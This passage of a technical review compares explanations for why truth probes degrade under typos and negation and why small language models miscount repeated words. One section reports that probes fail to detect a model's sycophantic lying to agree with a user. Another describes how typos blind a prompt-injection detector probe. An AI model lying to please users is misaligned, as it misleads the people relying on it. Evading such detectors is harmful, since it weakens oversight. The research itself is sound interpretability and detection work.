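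The design is stronger than that of most earlier studies, which used transferred probes. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a recent example of the older approach, a direction fitted to TruthfulQA questions had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on questions of the original kind, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases of held-out questions. Replacing a few words lowered the AUC about as much as translating the question into another language and back. This result is equally consistent with displacement and collapse.

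Haller's team instead trained new probes on the altered statements and tested them on other statements altered in the same way. The decline therefore shows that, at the layer and token the probe reads, typos don't just turn the truth direction by the same amount in every statement, because the new probes would have learned the turned direction.

Retraining doesn't rule out displacements that vary from statement to statement. In the two-number model, where the clean states are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), suppose half of the typos rotate the states 90° counterclockwise and half rotate them 90° clockwise. True statements then end up at (0, 1) or (0, −1), and so do false ones. Anyone who knew which kind of typo had occurred could still tell true statements from false ones, but a linear probe trained on the mixture would score 50%. A non-linear probe could succeed if the state also encoded the kind of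 typo, but it would need enough examples of each kind.

The decline also wasn't limited to questions that the model couldn't answer. On the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in their original wording, the neural-network probe's slope was −0.67, compared with −0.53 on all the questions. For P(True), the slopes were −0.67 and −0.59. If the model also answers the altered versions correctly, its final answer doesn't depend on whatever the probed states have lost.

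### Damaged sentences and weak probes

Some of the altered statements may have changed meaning. A random edit can turn "1945" into "1946" or "not" into "now", and several edits to a short statement may make a city's name unrecognisable. Machine translation also adds errors. Haller and colleagues describe the changes as preserving meaning, but they don't report having people check this.

Even a few badly altered statements limit the AUC a probe can reach. If the alterations reverse the truth of 10% of the statements in each class, a probe that detects truth perfectly will have an AUC of only 0.90 against the original labels. Making 20% of the statements unreadable has the same effect, because the probe will classify them at random and get half of them wrong.

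Stray punctuation gives better evidence of an internal failure because it leaves every letter in place and readers can usually ignore it. On True-False, AUC fell roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity for punctuation, typos and Yoda speak, so lost content is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

Unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the fall in AUC. Translation lowered AUC while hardly raising perplexity. Among MMLU topics, US history had a low perplexity of 6.3 but a steep slope of −1.80, while electrical engineering had a perplexity of 19.3 and a slope of only −0.20. But the history questions were more than ten times as long, and the clean AUC for electrical engineering was only 0.64, so it had less room to fall. The slope for virology was almost flat, at −0.05, but its clean AUC was 0.59, so the flat slope looks more like a sign of missing information than of robustness.

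The probes could also cause some of the decline. For Llama 3.1 8B, the neural-network probe has about 1.1 million weights, and the researchers trained it for only five passes through the data. The linear probe has about 4,100 weights and declined at a similar rate, so overfitting by the larger probe isn't the whole explanation. But if typos scatter the states in many directions, any probe needs more examples to find the same distinction. A learning curve would help test this. If AUC on the altered statements were still rising as the researchers added training examples, the information would be present and the probe would need more data to find it.

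The results for two models suggest that the probes sometimes failed. On Gemma 3 4B, the linear probe had a slope of 0.00, with a standard error of 0.00, on all four datasets. A working probe's results would vary a little between versions of a dataset, so these probes probably gave every statement nearly the same score. On Llama 3.1 70B, P(True) declined much less steeply than either probe. If the slopes are comparable between methods, the model was using information about truth that the probes didn't detect. On Llama 3.1 8B, P(True) declined faster than the probes, though the difference was smaller. This would happen if the model's internal states still carried some information about truth that it didn't use in its answers.

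The choice of layer could also explain the collapse. Haller and colleagues picked the best layer for each dataset using the original statements, then used the same layer for the altered ones. If a model needs a few more layers to process a misspelt name, a probe at the original layer might fail even though the information about whether the statement is true appears in a later layer.

### Reading the state a few tokens later

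A probe's token position matters as well as its layer. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), of the AI agent security company Zenity, studied a probe for prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in a model's input. A typo or missing punctuation mark rotated the state at the altered token by 43° to 56°, but the effect fell below 15% within about ten tokens. If that means 15% of the original angle, at most about 6° to 8° remained. The researchers found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B.

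The probe's accuracy results come only from Llama. With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless messages triggered the probe, about three common typos per message reduced the share of attacks it caught by 12.0 percentage points. Choosing a new threshold didn't recover all of the loss, so the typos did more than shift every score by the same amount. The table shows how much of the loss remained after two changes to the method.

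| Method | Remaining loss |
|---|---|
| Original probe | 12.0 points |
| Training on messages with typos | 3.7 points |
| Reading the state a few tokens later | 0.6 points |

For the last row, the researchers added a short fixed suffix after the user's message and read the model's state there. They also tried combining readings from several positions. This reduced the loss to at most 0.5 points when the typos were in one place, but the loss was still about 3.8 points when they were spread through the message.

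Training a new probe on text with typos recovered 8.3 of the 12 points, which favours displacement, because the new probe could use much of what the old one missed. Reading a few tokens later recovered almost all 12 points, so the model still had the information and could carry it forward. The 3.7 points that retraining did not recover would look like collapse if only the original position were read.

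Haller's team may have been reading states inside such a disturbed region. Their probes used the last token of each statement, and many statements were so short that any typo fell within ten tokens of the end. When punctuation was inserted every five characters, the last insertion was at most about a word from the end. The probes might therefore have done better if the team had added a short suffix to each statement and read the state after it.

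The representation of truth may not recover in the same way. Many words in a message can reveal an attack, so a typo in one of them may do little harm, but judging whether "The city of Surat is located in India" is true depends on recognising one name. P(True) is also measured more than ten tokens after the statement ends, and it still declined for most models. So the disturbance at the last token can't explain the whole result unless later layers also failed to use information that had recovered.

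After a milder kind of rewording, a probe could still read truth without retraining. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained on original answers was tested on answers to new questions, with a phrase such as "To be precise" or "Simply put" added to the start of some answers. Its AUC was 0.926, which was 7.2% lower than before the rewording. This was an easy test because the answers' own words stayed the same, but it shows that some changes of wording leave both the information and its direction mostly unchanged.

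### Negation and the choice of layer

Negation causes a different kind of failure, which depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." The probes were nearly perfect on these statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

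An AUC of 0 isn't a sign of collapse. It means that the probe separates the cases perfectly but ranks them in reverse. A formula with two truth directions, based on a 2024 study by Bürger and colleagues, explains how this can happen:

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is an average state, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction $t_G$ encodes truth whatever the wording, while $t_P$ reverses under negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns roughly $t_G + t_P$. If the two directions are perpendicular, its score for a negated statement, measured from the average state, is

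$$\tau\left(\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2\right)$$

The probe therefore ranks negated statements in reverse when $t_P$ is stronger, can't separate true ones from false ones when $t_P$ and $t_G$ are equally strong, and works when $t_G$ is stronger. Poulis and colleagues found all three cases in one model. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and from layer 16 on, $t_G$ was stronger. A researcher who looked only at layer 7 might conclude that the model has no general representation of truth, although one emerges a few layers later.

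These results may explain why negation left both kinds of probe in Haller's experiment as accurate as before. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes use layers from 16 onwards, where the representation of truth no longer depends much on polarity. A simpler possible explanation is that when every statement in a dataset is negated, a retrained probe can ignore the word "not", detect whether the city and country match, and reverse the answer. The probe's accuracy therefore shows that the model still represented the fact, but not that it combined the fact with the negation. P(True) did fall noticeably on negated statements, so the model may have represented the fact correctly and still misclassified the sentence.

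Asking the model to judge a statement also changes the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the originals, and probes trained without the added text failed at some layers. New probes could still separate true statements from false ones. When they kept the opening question but removed "Answer:", the directions closely matched the originals, so much of the change came from the closing word or from reading the model's internal state after it. A probe placed after a suffix should be trained at that position, because the direction that works at the end of the statement may not work there.

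### General and specific truth directions

Ying and colleagues tested whether truth directions in Llama 3.3 70B differ between subjects even without a perturbation, as fragmentation predicts. They used five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fictional stories and judgements about ethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others.

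The probes failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUC of about 0.55. One was sycophantic lying, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with a user. The other used true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, so telling the truth broke the user's expectation. Training on all the datasets together overcame this failure.

The researchers also explain why the angle between two probes can be misleading. Probes may differ a lot along directions in which the states hardly vary, and this has almost no effect on their predictions. They therefore weight the comparison by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the test states:

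$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

For example, the ordinary cosine between the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) is −0.8, which suggests they disagree strongly. But if the states have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second, the cosine weighted by these variances is 0.83, and the probes mostly agree. In Ying's data, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A low ordinary cosine between probes trained before and after a rewording is therefore weak evidence that the truth direction has moved.

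To test whether the model encodes different kinds of truth separately, the researchers removed everything in the states that linearly predicted one kind, then trained new probes for the others. Each new probe still worked perfectly on its own kind of truth but transferred to only some of the other kinds. This suggests that the different kinds of truth share some directions but not all, so they have neither a single common representation nor entirely separate ones.

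### Why a pooled probe can succeed

The two-number model showed that a pooled probe can succeed even if two wordings have separate encodings. The same is true for any number of contexts. Suppose there are $k$ contexts and truth has its own direction in each, $u_1$ to $u_k$, all of length 1 and perpendicular to one another. True and false statements in context $i$ have the states $u_i$ and $-u_i$. Now consider the probe

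$$w = u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_k$$

It gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one a score of −1, because each state lies along only one of the directions in the sum.

A better test is to try the probe on a context left out of training. The probe will still work there if all contexts share one truth direction, but it will do no better than chance if each context has its own, because $w$ has no component along the new one. With separate directions, true and false statements are also closer together along $w$. They are $2/\sqrt{k}$ apart for $k$ contexts, or 0.76 for seven, compared with 2 for a single shared direction.

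Another test is to remove $w$ from the states and train a second pooled probe. If each context has exactly one separate direction, no second probe can work in every context. Removing $w$ turns each $u_i$ into $u_i - w/k$, and these remainders sum to zero over the $k$ contexts. Any new probe's scores for the true statements therefore also sum to zero, so they can't all be positive.

Ying and colleagues ran a procedure of this kind and found, one after another, five perpendicular directions that worked well across all their datasets. This rules out the simplest version of fragmentation, in which each context has just one direction and shares it with no other context. Either the contexts share some directions, or each has several of its own that the successive probes could combine.

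Steering gives some evidence about which directions the model uses. Ying and colleagues shifted Llama 3.1 8B's activations along different truth directions on 1,024 factual questions. They measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one dataset increased this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction reduced it by 0.07. They suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the answer.

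A pooled direction made of separate ones should have a weaker effect, because a step of length 1 along $w$ moves the state by only $1/\sqrt{k}$ along each of them. This doesn't explain why the effect was negative. One possible reason is that the general direction included sycophancy, since the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm on these questions. The effects are also very small, raising the odds of the right answer against the wrong one by about 5% or lowering them by about 7%, and the comparison involves only one general direction. This is therefore weak evidence that general truth directions play no part in the model's answers.

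### Changing the meaning of "true"

A truth direction can also change while the model's internal states stay the same. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) kept the statements the same and changed which ones counted as true. They tested sixteen open models on statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions, including some that are neither true nor false. Some of these used invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and others came from fiction, as in "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean".

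They trained a linear probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled one of the other groups as true, retrained the probe on the same states, and counted how many of its judgements changed. As a control, they relabelled random vectors with the same average and variance as real states. The table gives the share of judgements that changed.

| Group relabelled as true | City locations | Medical treatments | Word definitions |
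|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Fiction | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Random vectors | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

The counts behind the 8.2%, 887 of 9,888 judgements, give 9.0%. For word definitions, in about 80% of the changes after relabelling invented names, the first probe had classified the statement as true and the second had not.

The results from Dies and colleagues support a claim about probes, which is narrower than their conclusion that unfamiliar statements expose a weakness in how models represent truth. The model's internal states never changed. When a probe is trained to group "Dostab is a scencer" with true definitions, familiarity no longer works as a sign of truth, and the probe may need a quite different direction. The first probe may therefore have measured truth and familiarity together.

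This could affect tests with typos, because a misspelt name is often unfamiliar. A model may treat "Surta" much as it treats "Norminsk", as the name of a place it has never encountered. The states for invented names were also fairly close to those for real statements. For word definitions, their average distance from the true statements was 0.33, compared with 1.41 for fiction. If typos move statements towards the group with invented names, the model may have failed to recognise a name while its general representation of truth still works. None of these studies tested this directly.

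### What would decide between collapse and displacement

When a longer text contains a few typos, the evidence suggests that the representation is displaced near the altered words and recovers a few tokens later. That evidence comes from a probe for malicious prompts on one model, so applying it to truth is an inference. Negation doesn't seem to cause collapse either, since the same states still separate true from false, although the ranking is reversed in early layers and correct only in later ones. Some evidence suggests that fragmentation explains why truth probes fail on certain kinds of lying, but the typo results can all be explained without it.

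The results for heavy noise and translation are harder to explain. Retrained probes declined under both, and P(True) generally declined as the text became less familiar, so some information may have been lost. But damaged sentences, unrecognised names, the use of a fixed layer and too few training examples could each explain part of the decline. The evidence is therefore not enough to conclude that language models' knowledge is brittle in general.

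An experimenter could narrow this down by repeating Haller's test on statements that people can still read and judge correctly. They would add a fixed suffix to each statement and train new probes at every layer, both at the statement's last token and after the suffix, on increasing numbers of examples. If no probe could detect truth, however many examples it was trained on, collapse would become the best explanation. If probes could detect it after the suffix but not at the last token, the loss would be limited to that token. If they could detect it everywhere but the model still judged the statements wrongly, the problem would be in how the model computes its answer.

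## Why language models miscount: lost information or a failure to report it

Counting is a convenient test of the rival accounts because the right answer is exact and adding one item changes it. Small language models are also surprisingly bad at it. When asked how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples, Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 every time. On the collapse account, the model's final state is almost the same for ten apples as for eleven, so the output layer can't distinguish them. Alternatively, the state contains the count but the model doesn't output it, either because it doesn't compute the answer from the count (readout failure) or because a later component outweighs it (override).

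### How long inputs become indistinguishable

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, give the strongest theoretical argument for collapse. They compare an input with the same input plus one more copy of its last token. They prove that, under certain conditions, the final states for the two inputs become arbitrarily close as the inputs get longer.

The reason is that attention weights sum to one, so a head computes an average. Suppose a head gives equal weight to 20 tokens of instructions and $n$ apples. The apples' share of the average is

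$$\frac{n}{n + 20}$$

Going from 10 apples to 11 raises the share from 0.333 to 0.355, but going from 101 to 102 raises it only from 0.8347 to 0.8361. Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so the shares for 101 and 102 apples both round to 0.8359. If rounding removes the difference everywhere in the model, the model has to give both lists the same answer, so at least one answer will be wrong.

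The theorem has three main conditions. The token vectors must be bounded, which is a mild requirement. The extra token must repeat the last one, because otherwise the two final positions start from different vectors and the residual stream can preserve the difference. The influence of token positions must fade to zero with distance. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that rotary position encoding, which Llama and Gemma models use, may not always meet this condition. The theorem also applies only to "long enough" inputs, and it doesn't specify how long.

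Barbero and colleagues measured the final states of Gemma 7B to find out when collapse might matter in practice. They gave the model a question about how many ones a sequence contained, followed by a row of ones. At about 50 digits, adding another one changed the final state by little more than the rounding error. With random digits, the difference shrank more slowly. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. Collapse is therefore a realistic explanation for this model's miscounts on runs of 50 or more identical tokens, but these measurements don't explain errors on a list of ten.

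Even when neighbouring counts collapse, a model can still represent the approximate total. In the example with 20 instruction tokens, the shares for 100 and 200 apples are 0.83 and 0.91, about 19 rounding steps apart. A model might therefore confuse 101 with 102, but not 100 with 200. Gemini 1.5, a 2024 Google model, made much larger errors. When Barbero's team asked it to add up a row of ones, it often answered 100 for rows of about 100 or more. They suggest that it was estimating the number rather than counting. Collapse could explain why the estimate wasn't exact, but not why the model favoured 100.

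### Over-squashing

The same researchers asked Gemini for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero. At about 300 digits, it began to answer 1. It did better when the zero came first and the question was about the first digit. They attribute the difference to over-squashing, a loss of sensitivity to individual tokens as information from the whole input converges on the last position. Their bound on a token's influence is

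$$\left\| \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial v_i} \right\| \le C \sum_{\text{paths } i \to n} \ \prod_{\text{steps}} \bar{\alpha}$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector of token $i$, $y_n$ is the final state at the last position and $C$ is a constant. At each layer, a path from token $i$ to the last position either stays in place or moves to a later token. Each $\bar{\alpha}$ is the attention weight for one step, adjusted for normalisation, plus one if the path stays in place. In a model with three layers and five tokens, 15 paths lead from the first token to the last position, but only one leads there from the last token. Early tokens therefore have more opportunities to affect the answer.

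This is only an upper limit, so a token with many paths may still have little influence. The derivation also treats the attention weights as if they didn't depend on the input. Adding a hint that the digit wasn't necessarily a 1 helped considerably. This suggests that the zero was missing from the last position but still represented elsewhere in the model, and that the right prompt could bring it to the last position.

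*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined how six models represent counts near their capacity limits, beyond which they no longer counted reliably. Linear probes read counts below the limit well, with R-squared values of 0.94 to 0.999 on counts left out of training. Between 1.0 and 1.2 times the limit, each extra item should have raised the probe's reading by one. At the earliest recorded layer, the reading rose by only 0.32 to 0.51 per item in five models and 0.06 in the sixth. At the last recorded layer, the reading fell as items were added in all six models.

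This is consistent with a partial collapse that begins at about the point where the answers go wrong. But the probes were transferred from smaller counts, where they were trained, so it is also consistent with displacement.

### Ten apples

For short lists, most of the evidence points to a failure to report the count. Venkatesh gave five models a list of ten apples and asked them to reply with only the number. The table shows their answers when spaces or commas separated the words.

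| Model | Spaces | Commas |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 |

The comma prompts also changed the wording of the instruction. Llama-3.2-3B still answered correctly under the original instruction when new lines and vertical bars were used between the words, so its improvement doesn't depend on the new wording. The result for Qwen2.5-1.5B is less certain, because Venkatesh also reports that no separator helped that model. The fact that separators help doesn't by itself rule out collapse, since commas also kept Gemma's states distinct.

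The main evidence against collapse comes from probes that predicted the number of repeated words from the state at the last token. Among the models that miscounted, R-squared was above 0.99 at every layer after the embedding in Llama-3.2-1B, at least 0.93 in Llama-3.2-3B, and above 0.96 in the late layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. It was lower at the final layer of the two models that answered correctly, where it fell to 0.86 and 0.84.

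### A count, or the length of the prompt?

The probes may have been detecting the prompt's length rather than a count. Venkatesh trained each one on 13 prompts, which contained 3 to 15 copies of the same word in the same template. Every extra word made the prompt one token longer, so the count always equalled the prompt's length minus a constant. A state that encoded only the position of the last token would have given the probe a perfect score.

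No control in the study varies length and count separately. Even in the comparison lists of different words, each word adds one token. The probe's R-squared was −0.17 at the embedding layer, so it couldn't predict the count from the last token's own vector. But this doesn't rule out that the probe relies on position, because these models introduce position only when attention begins, which is also where the probe starts to work.

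One of Venkatesh's prompts could test this by replacing one of the ten apples with "banana", which leaves ten words but only nine apples. A probe trained on the apple lists should output about 9 if it detects the count and about 10 if it detects length. Venkatesh doesn't report the probe's output for this prompt, but Qwen2.5-3B answered 10, which suggests the model may have partly relied on length even when it counted correctly.

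If the probes did detect length, the models still had a useful cue, since they could in principle subtract the length of the instructions. But a model with this cue may not have counted the apples, so a wrong answer wouldn't show that it had failed to use a finished count.

### Removing the block that writes the wrong number

Venkatesh used the logit lens to trace each wrong answer to an MLP block about 85% to 93% of the way through the model. In Llama-3.2-1B, the lens showed "12" before the block at layer 14 and "8" after it. Venkatesh concludes that such blocks overwrite a correctly encoded count. If so, removing the block should restore the right answer. The table gives the results for lists of different lengths. In the "zero" rows, Venkatesh set the block's output to zero. In the "average" row, Venkatesh replaced the output with the block's average output on lists of ten different words.

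| True count | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, unchanged | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, zero | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, zero | 8 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, average | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the block never corrected an answer, and it made the one correct answer wrong. Before this block, the lens favoured "12" for every list of 8 to 15 words, so the block seems to have replaced one fixed number with another rather than overwritten the right count. Readout failure fits this model better than override, although the lens can miss information that isn't yet in the form the output layer uses.

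The evidence for override is stronger in the larger model. With the block's output replaced by the average output, Llama-3.2-3B gave the right count for three of the six lists and was off by one for the others. Its answers ranged from 8 to 14 as the lists got longer, even though the average came from lists of ten items and might have pushed them towards 10. However, neither edit produced a 10 for the list of ten apples.

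The block's influence also depends on the rest of the prompt. When Venkatesh reworded the instruction as "How many times does the word...", Llama-3.2-3B correctly answered 10, even though the block still raised the score of 14 relative to 10. The increase was 1.06, compared with 1.75 in the original prompt.

### Separating the count from the length

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, used 4,320 prompts, each containing a short passage and a question such as "How many cats are in the passage?" The prompts covered every combination of six counts, three levels of distracting animals, four passage lengths and three ways of spacing the cats, with 20 examples of each combination. A probe can't predict the count from passage length, because passages of the same length contain different numbers of cats.

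On Qwen3-8B, linear probes predicted the count with an R-squared of up to 0.997. However, these probes read the average of the states at the words for the animal being counted, while the model computes its answer at the last token. Suppose the state at each mention of a cat encodes how many cats have appeared so far. With $c$ cats, the average of these running totals is $(c + 1)/2$, so a probe can recover $c$ exactly even if the state at the last token contains nothing about the count.

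Garcia also trained probes at the last token, which largely answers this objection. The probes' R-squared was at least 0.99 from layer 2 onwards. On separate prompts with one to nine items, rounding a probe's prediction gave the right count 98.7% of the time. When Qwen3-8B had to choose among the nine digits at the same position, it was right only 13.7% of the time, little better than the 11% expected from guessing. This is stronger evidence than Venkatesh's that, in short passages, a count reaches the answer position.

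### Does the count point in the wrong direction?

Garcia explains the gap geometrically. The probes read the count along directions nearly perpendicular to the output matrix's rows for numbers, with an average absolute cosine of 0.016. Garcia concludes that the model stores the count in a form that the output layer can't readily use.

By this measure, the probe directions are about as unrelated to the number rows as random directions are. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 0.016 for Qwen3-8B's 4,096-dimensional states, and Garcia's own random directions averaged 0.013. The measurement therefore doesn't show that training has specially hidden the count from the output layer.

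A small cosine also doesn't show that the count has little effect on the answer, because the change in a digit's score depends on how far the state moves as well as the direction. The digit rows have an average length of 1.455, so if one more cat moved the state by 100 units at a cosine of 0.016, the score would change by 1.455 × 100 × 0.016, or about 2.3, which could decide a close choice. We would need to know how far the state moves to judge whether the output layer is insensitive to the count.

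The direction that best predicts the count may also differ from the direction in which the states move as the count changes. Garcia tested the latter by subtracting average states for different counts. The resulting directions had an average cosine of 0.038 with the number rows, about three times the random value. Garcia describes this as near random, but elsewhere interprets a cosine 3.3 times that of the count as a sign of alignment.

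The original comparison could have been misleading because it used states at the animal words, which the output layer never reads. But the cosine was even lower at the last token, at most 0.014. A stronger objection comes from prompts in more natural language, such as "In the park, I saw...". Qwen3-8B answered 88.7% of these correctly, although the cosine was still only 0.015. The model could write several tokens in this test, so it may have computed some answers while writing them. Still, a low cosine at the end of the prompt doesn't prevent a correct answer.

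### Two repairs and a problem of format

Garcia tried two repairs on Qwen3-8B. One retrained only the nine output rows for the digits 1 to 9, which hold 36,864 weights. The other added low-rank adapters with 7.67 million weights to the parts of the attention blocks that compute queries and values. The table gives the share of correct answers in three tests. The first test allows only the nine digits, the second allows any next token, and the third lets the model write freely.

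| Method | Nine digits only | Any next token | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Retrained digit rows | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention adapters | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

The second row of the table combines two versions of the repair. When the model always takes the most probable token, the first token it generates freely is the same as its answer in the "any next token" test, so a single version couldn't score 60.3% on one and zero on the other if the prompts were the same. The 60.3% comes from rows that Garcia specifically trained to beat every other token. In a related test of rows without this training, the model's first eight tokens never included a digit. The zero is therefore a failure of format and doesn't show whether those rows could identify the right number. When Garcia forced the model to generate a digit, these rows were right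 59.2% of the time.

Format also makes the unmodified model's 13.7% accuracy an uncertain measure of how badly it counts. On all 600 baseline prompts, its most probable next token was a non-digit, such as a space, a new line or a punctuation mark. Forcing it to choose a digit there may have interrupted an answer it would have computed one or more tokens later. The model counted badly in all of these tests, but its accuracy in other versions of free generation ranged from 0.1% to 38.8%, depending on the prompt format and the length limit.

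Retraining the digit rows is much like training a nine-way linear probe on the final state. Its success shows that the state contains usable information about the count, but doesn't prove that the original rows caused the failure. Retraining worked well for small counts, with 92% accuracy for one item and 100% for two, but accuracy was only 31% for seven.

The attention adapters work in free generation, but their training may have taught the model to count better, to begin its answer with a digit, or both. Attention also may not be the best place for them. In a comparison with one run per location, adapters in the MLP blocks reached 96.0% and attention adapters 63.5%. This ranking is unreliable because the same kind of attention adapter had reached 94.5% to 97.0% in other runs on this task. Still, repairs outside attention can clearly work too.

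### Reading the same state as the output layer

*RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) avoids the difference in reading position by training probes on the state that the output layer reads. Khoshnoodi and Bargal asked models that process video how many times an action repeated, from 1 to 20. Some clips showed people exercising, and others showed simple shapes that flashed, moved or changed colour. The clips of shapes all lasted four seconds, so their duration gave no clue to the count. The table gives the share of answers within one of the true count for the two models with probes.

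| Clips and true count | Cosmos-Reason2-8B: answer | Cosmos-Reason2-8B: probe | Qwen3-VL-8B: answer | Qwen3-VL-8B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise, 1–6 | 56.0% | 68.0% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Exercise, 7–13 | 40.7% | 39.7% | 14.0% | 37.9% |
| Exercise, 14–20 | 19.4% | 45.6% | 4.7% | 39.4% |
| Artificial, 1–6 | 53.8% | 92.3% | 58.4% | 93.9% |
| Artificial, 14–20 | 0.0% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 93.5% |

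The probe in the last row may not have read a count, although this row looks like the clearest case of models failing to report one. Qwen3-VL received 16 frames per clip, and Cosmos-Reason2 received four frames per second, or 16 for a four-second clip. Showing a shape change and change back takes at least two frames, so 16 frames can't directly show more than eight repetitions. At higher counts, the probe may have learned which pattern of frames goes with each label. It could also be reading speed, because the clips have a fixed duration and those with more repetitions change faster.

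The artificial clips with one to six repetitions are a fairer test because the models saw at least two frames of each repetition. The probes still did much better than the models' answers on them. For exercise clips, Cosmos-Reason2 usually received more frames, with a median of 57. Its probe did clearly better than its answers at high counts, but not between 7 and 13. Duration doesn't seem to explain this advantage, because after adjusting for it, the probe's predictions correlated with the true count at 0.71, compared with 0.33 for the model's answers.

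Khoshnoodi and Bargal also found that the models' answers clustered on a few numbers, whatever the true count. For example, 10 made up 13.7% of answers and 12 made up 7.6%. This resembles Gemini's tendency to answer 100 and Llama-3.2-1B's repeated answer of 8. The clustering is consistent with both readout failure, in which the model defaults to a common number, and override, in which a component actively writes one.

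*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports a similar gap for text, using probes trained on the last layer's state at the answer position in seven models. On prompts that the models got wrong, the probes identified the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% when the labels were shuffled. Probes trained to predict the number that the model had written were right only 40% to 76% of the time. The model computes at least the first token of that number from the same state, so these lower scores also show how much information a linear probe can miss.

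### What could separate override from readout failure

Collapse and missing information are unlikely to be general explanations for miscounting in short lists. The strongest evidence is the success of Garcia's last-token probes, which length alone can't explain. Displacement remains possible because the useful direction may change with the prompt format. Output rows that Garcia trained on natural-language prompts scored 18.0% on the synthetic ones, below the unmodified model's 20.7%. Readout failure and override also remain possible, perhaps in different models.

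Collapse is still a serious explanation for miscounts in long runs of identical tokens, especially when the model computes at low precision. The evidence for it is weaker for long inputs with varied content or separators. Training new probes on counts above a model's capacity limit would help distinguish collapse from displacement, if the prompts were matched in length.

As in the two-number model, a retrained probe can't distinguish override from readout failure, so an experimenter would have to change the output of the late blocks. Each prompt could contain 60 words, 3 to 15 of them "apple". For each late attention or MLP block, the experimenter would replace the output at the last token with the block's average output there across all the counts, which contains no information about the particular count. They would then plot the model's answers against the true counts.

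If the block was overriding the count, the answers should rise by about one for each extra apple once its output is replaced. If the problem is readout failure, no such replacement should make the answers follow the count, although the answer might change to a different wrong number. Venkatesh's results suggest that the two Llama models could miscount for different reasons. With the average output in place, Llama-3.2-3B's answers rose by about 0.9 per word, while removing the block in Llama-3.2-1B mostly left the answer at 8 or changed it to 16.

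The experimenter should also try each replacement on prompts that the model counts correctly. Some late blocks may turn the count into a digit, and averaging their output would stop the answers from following the count even if another block caused the override. Several blocks might also jointly produce the wrong number, so groups of neighbouring blocks would need the same test.
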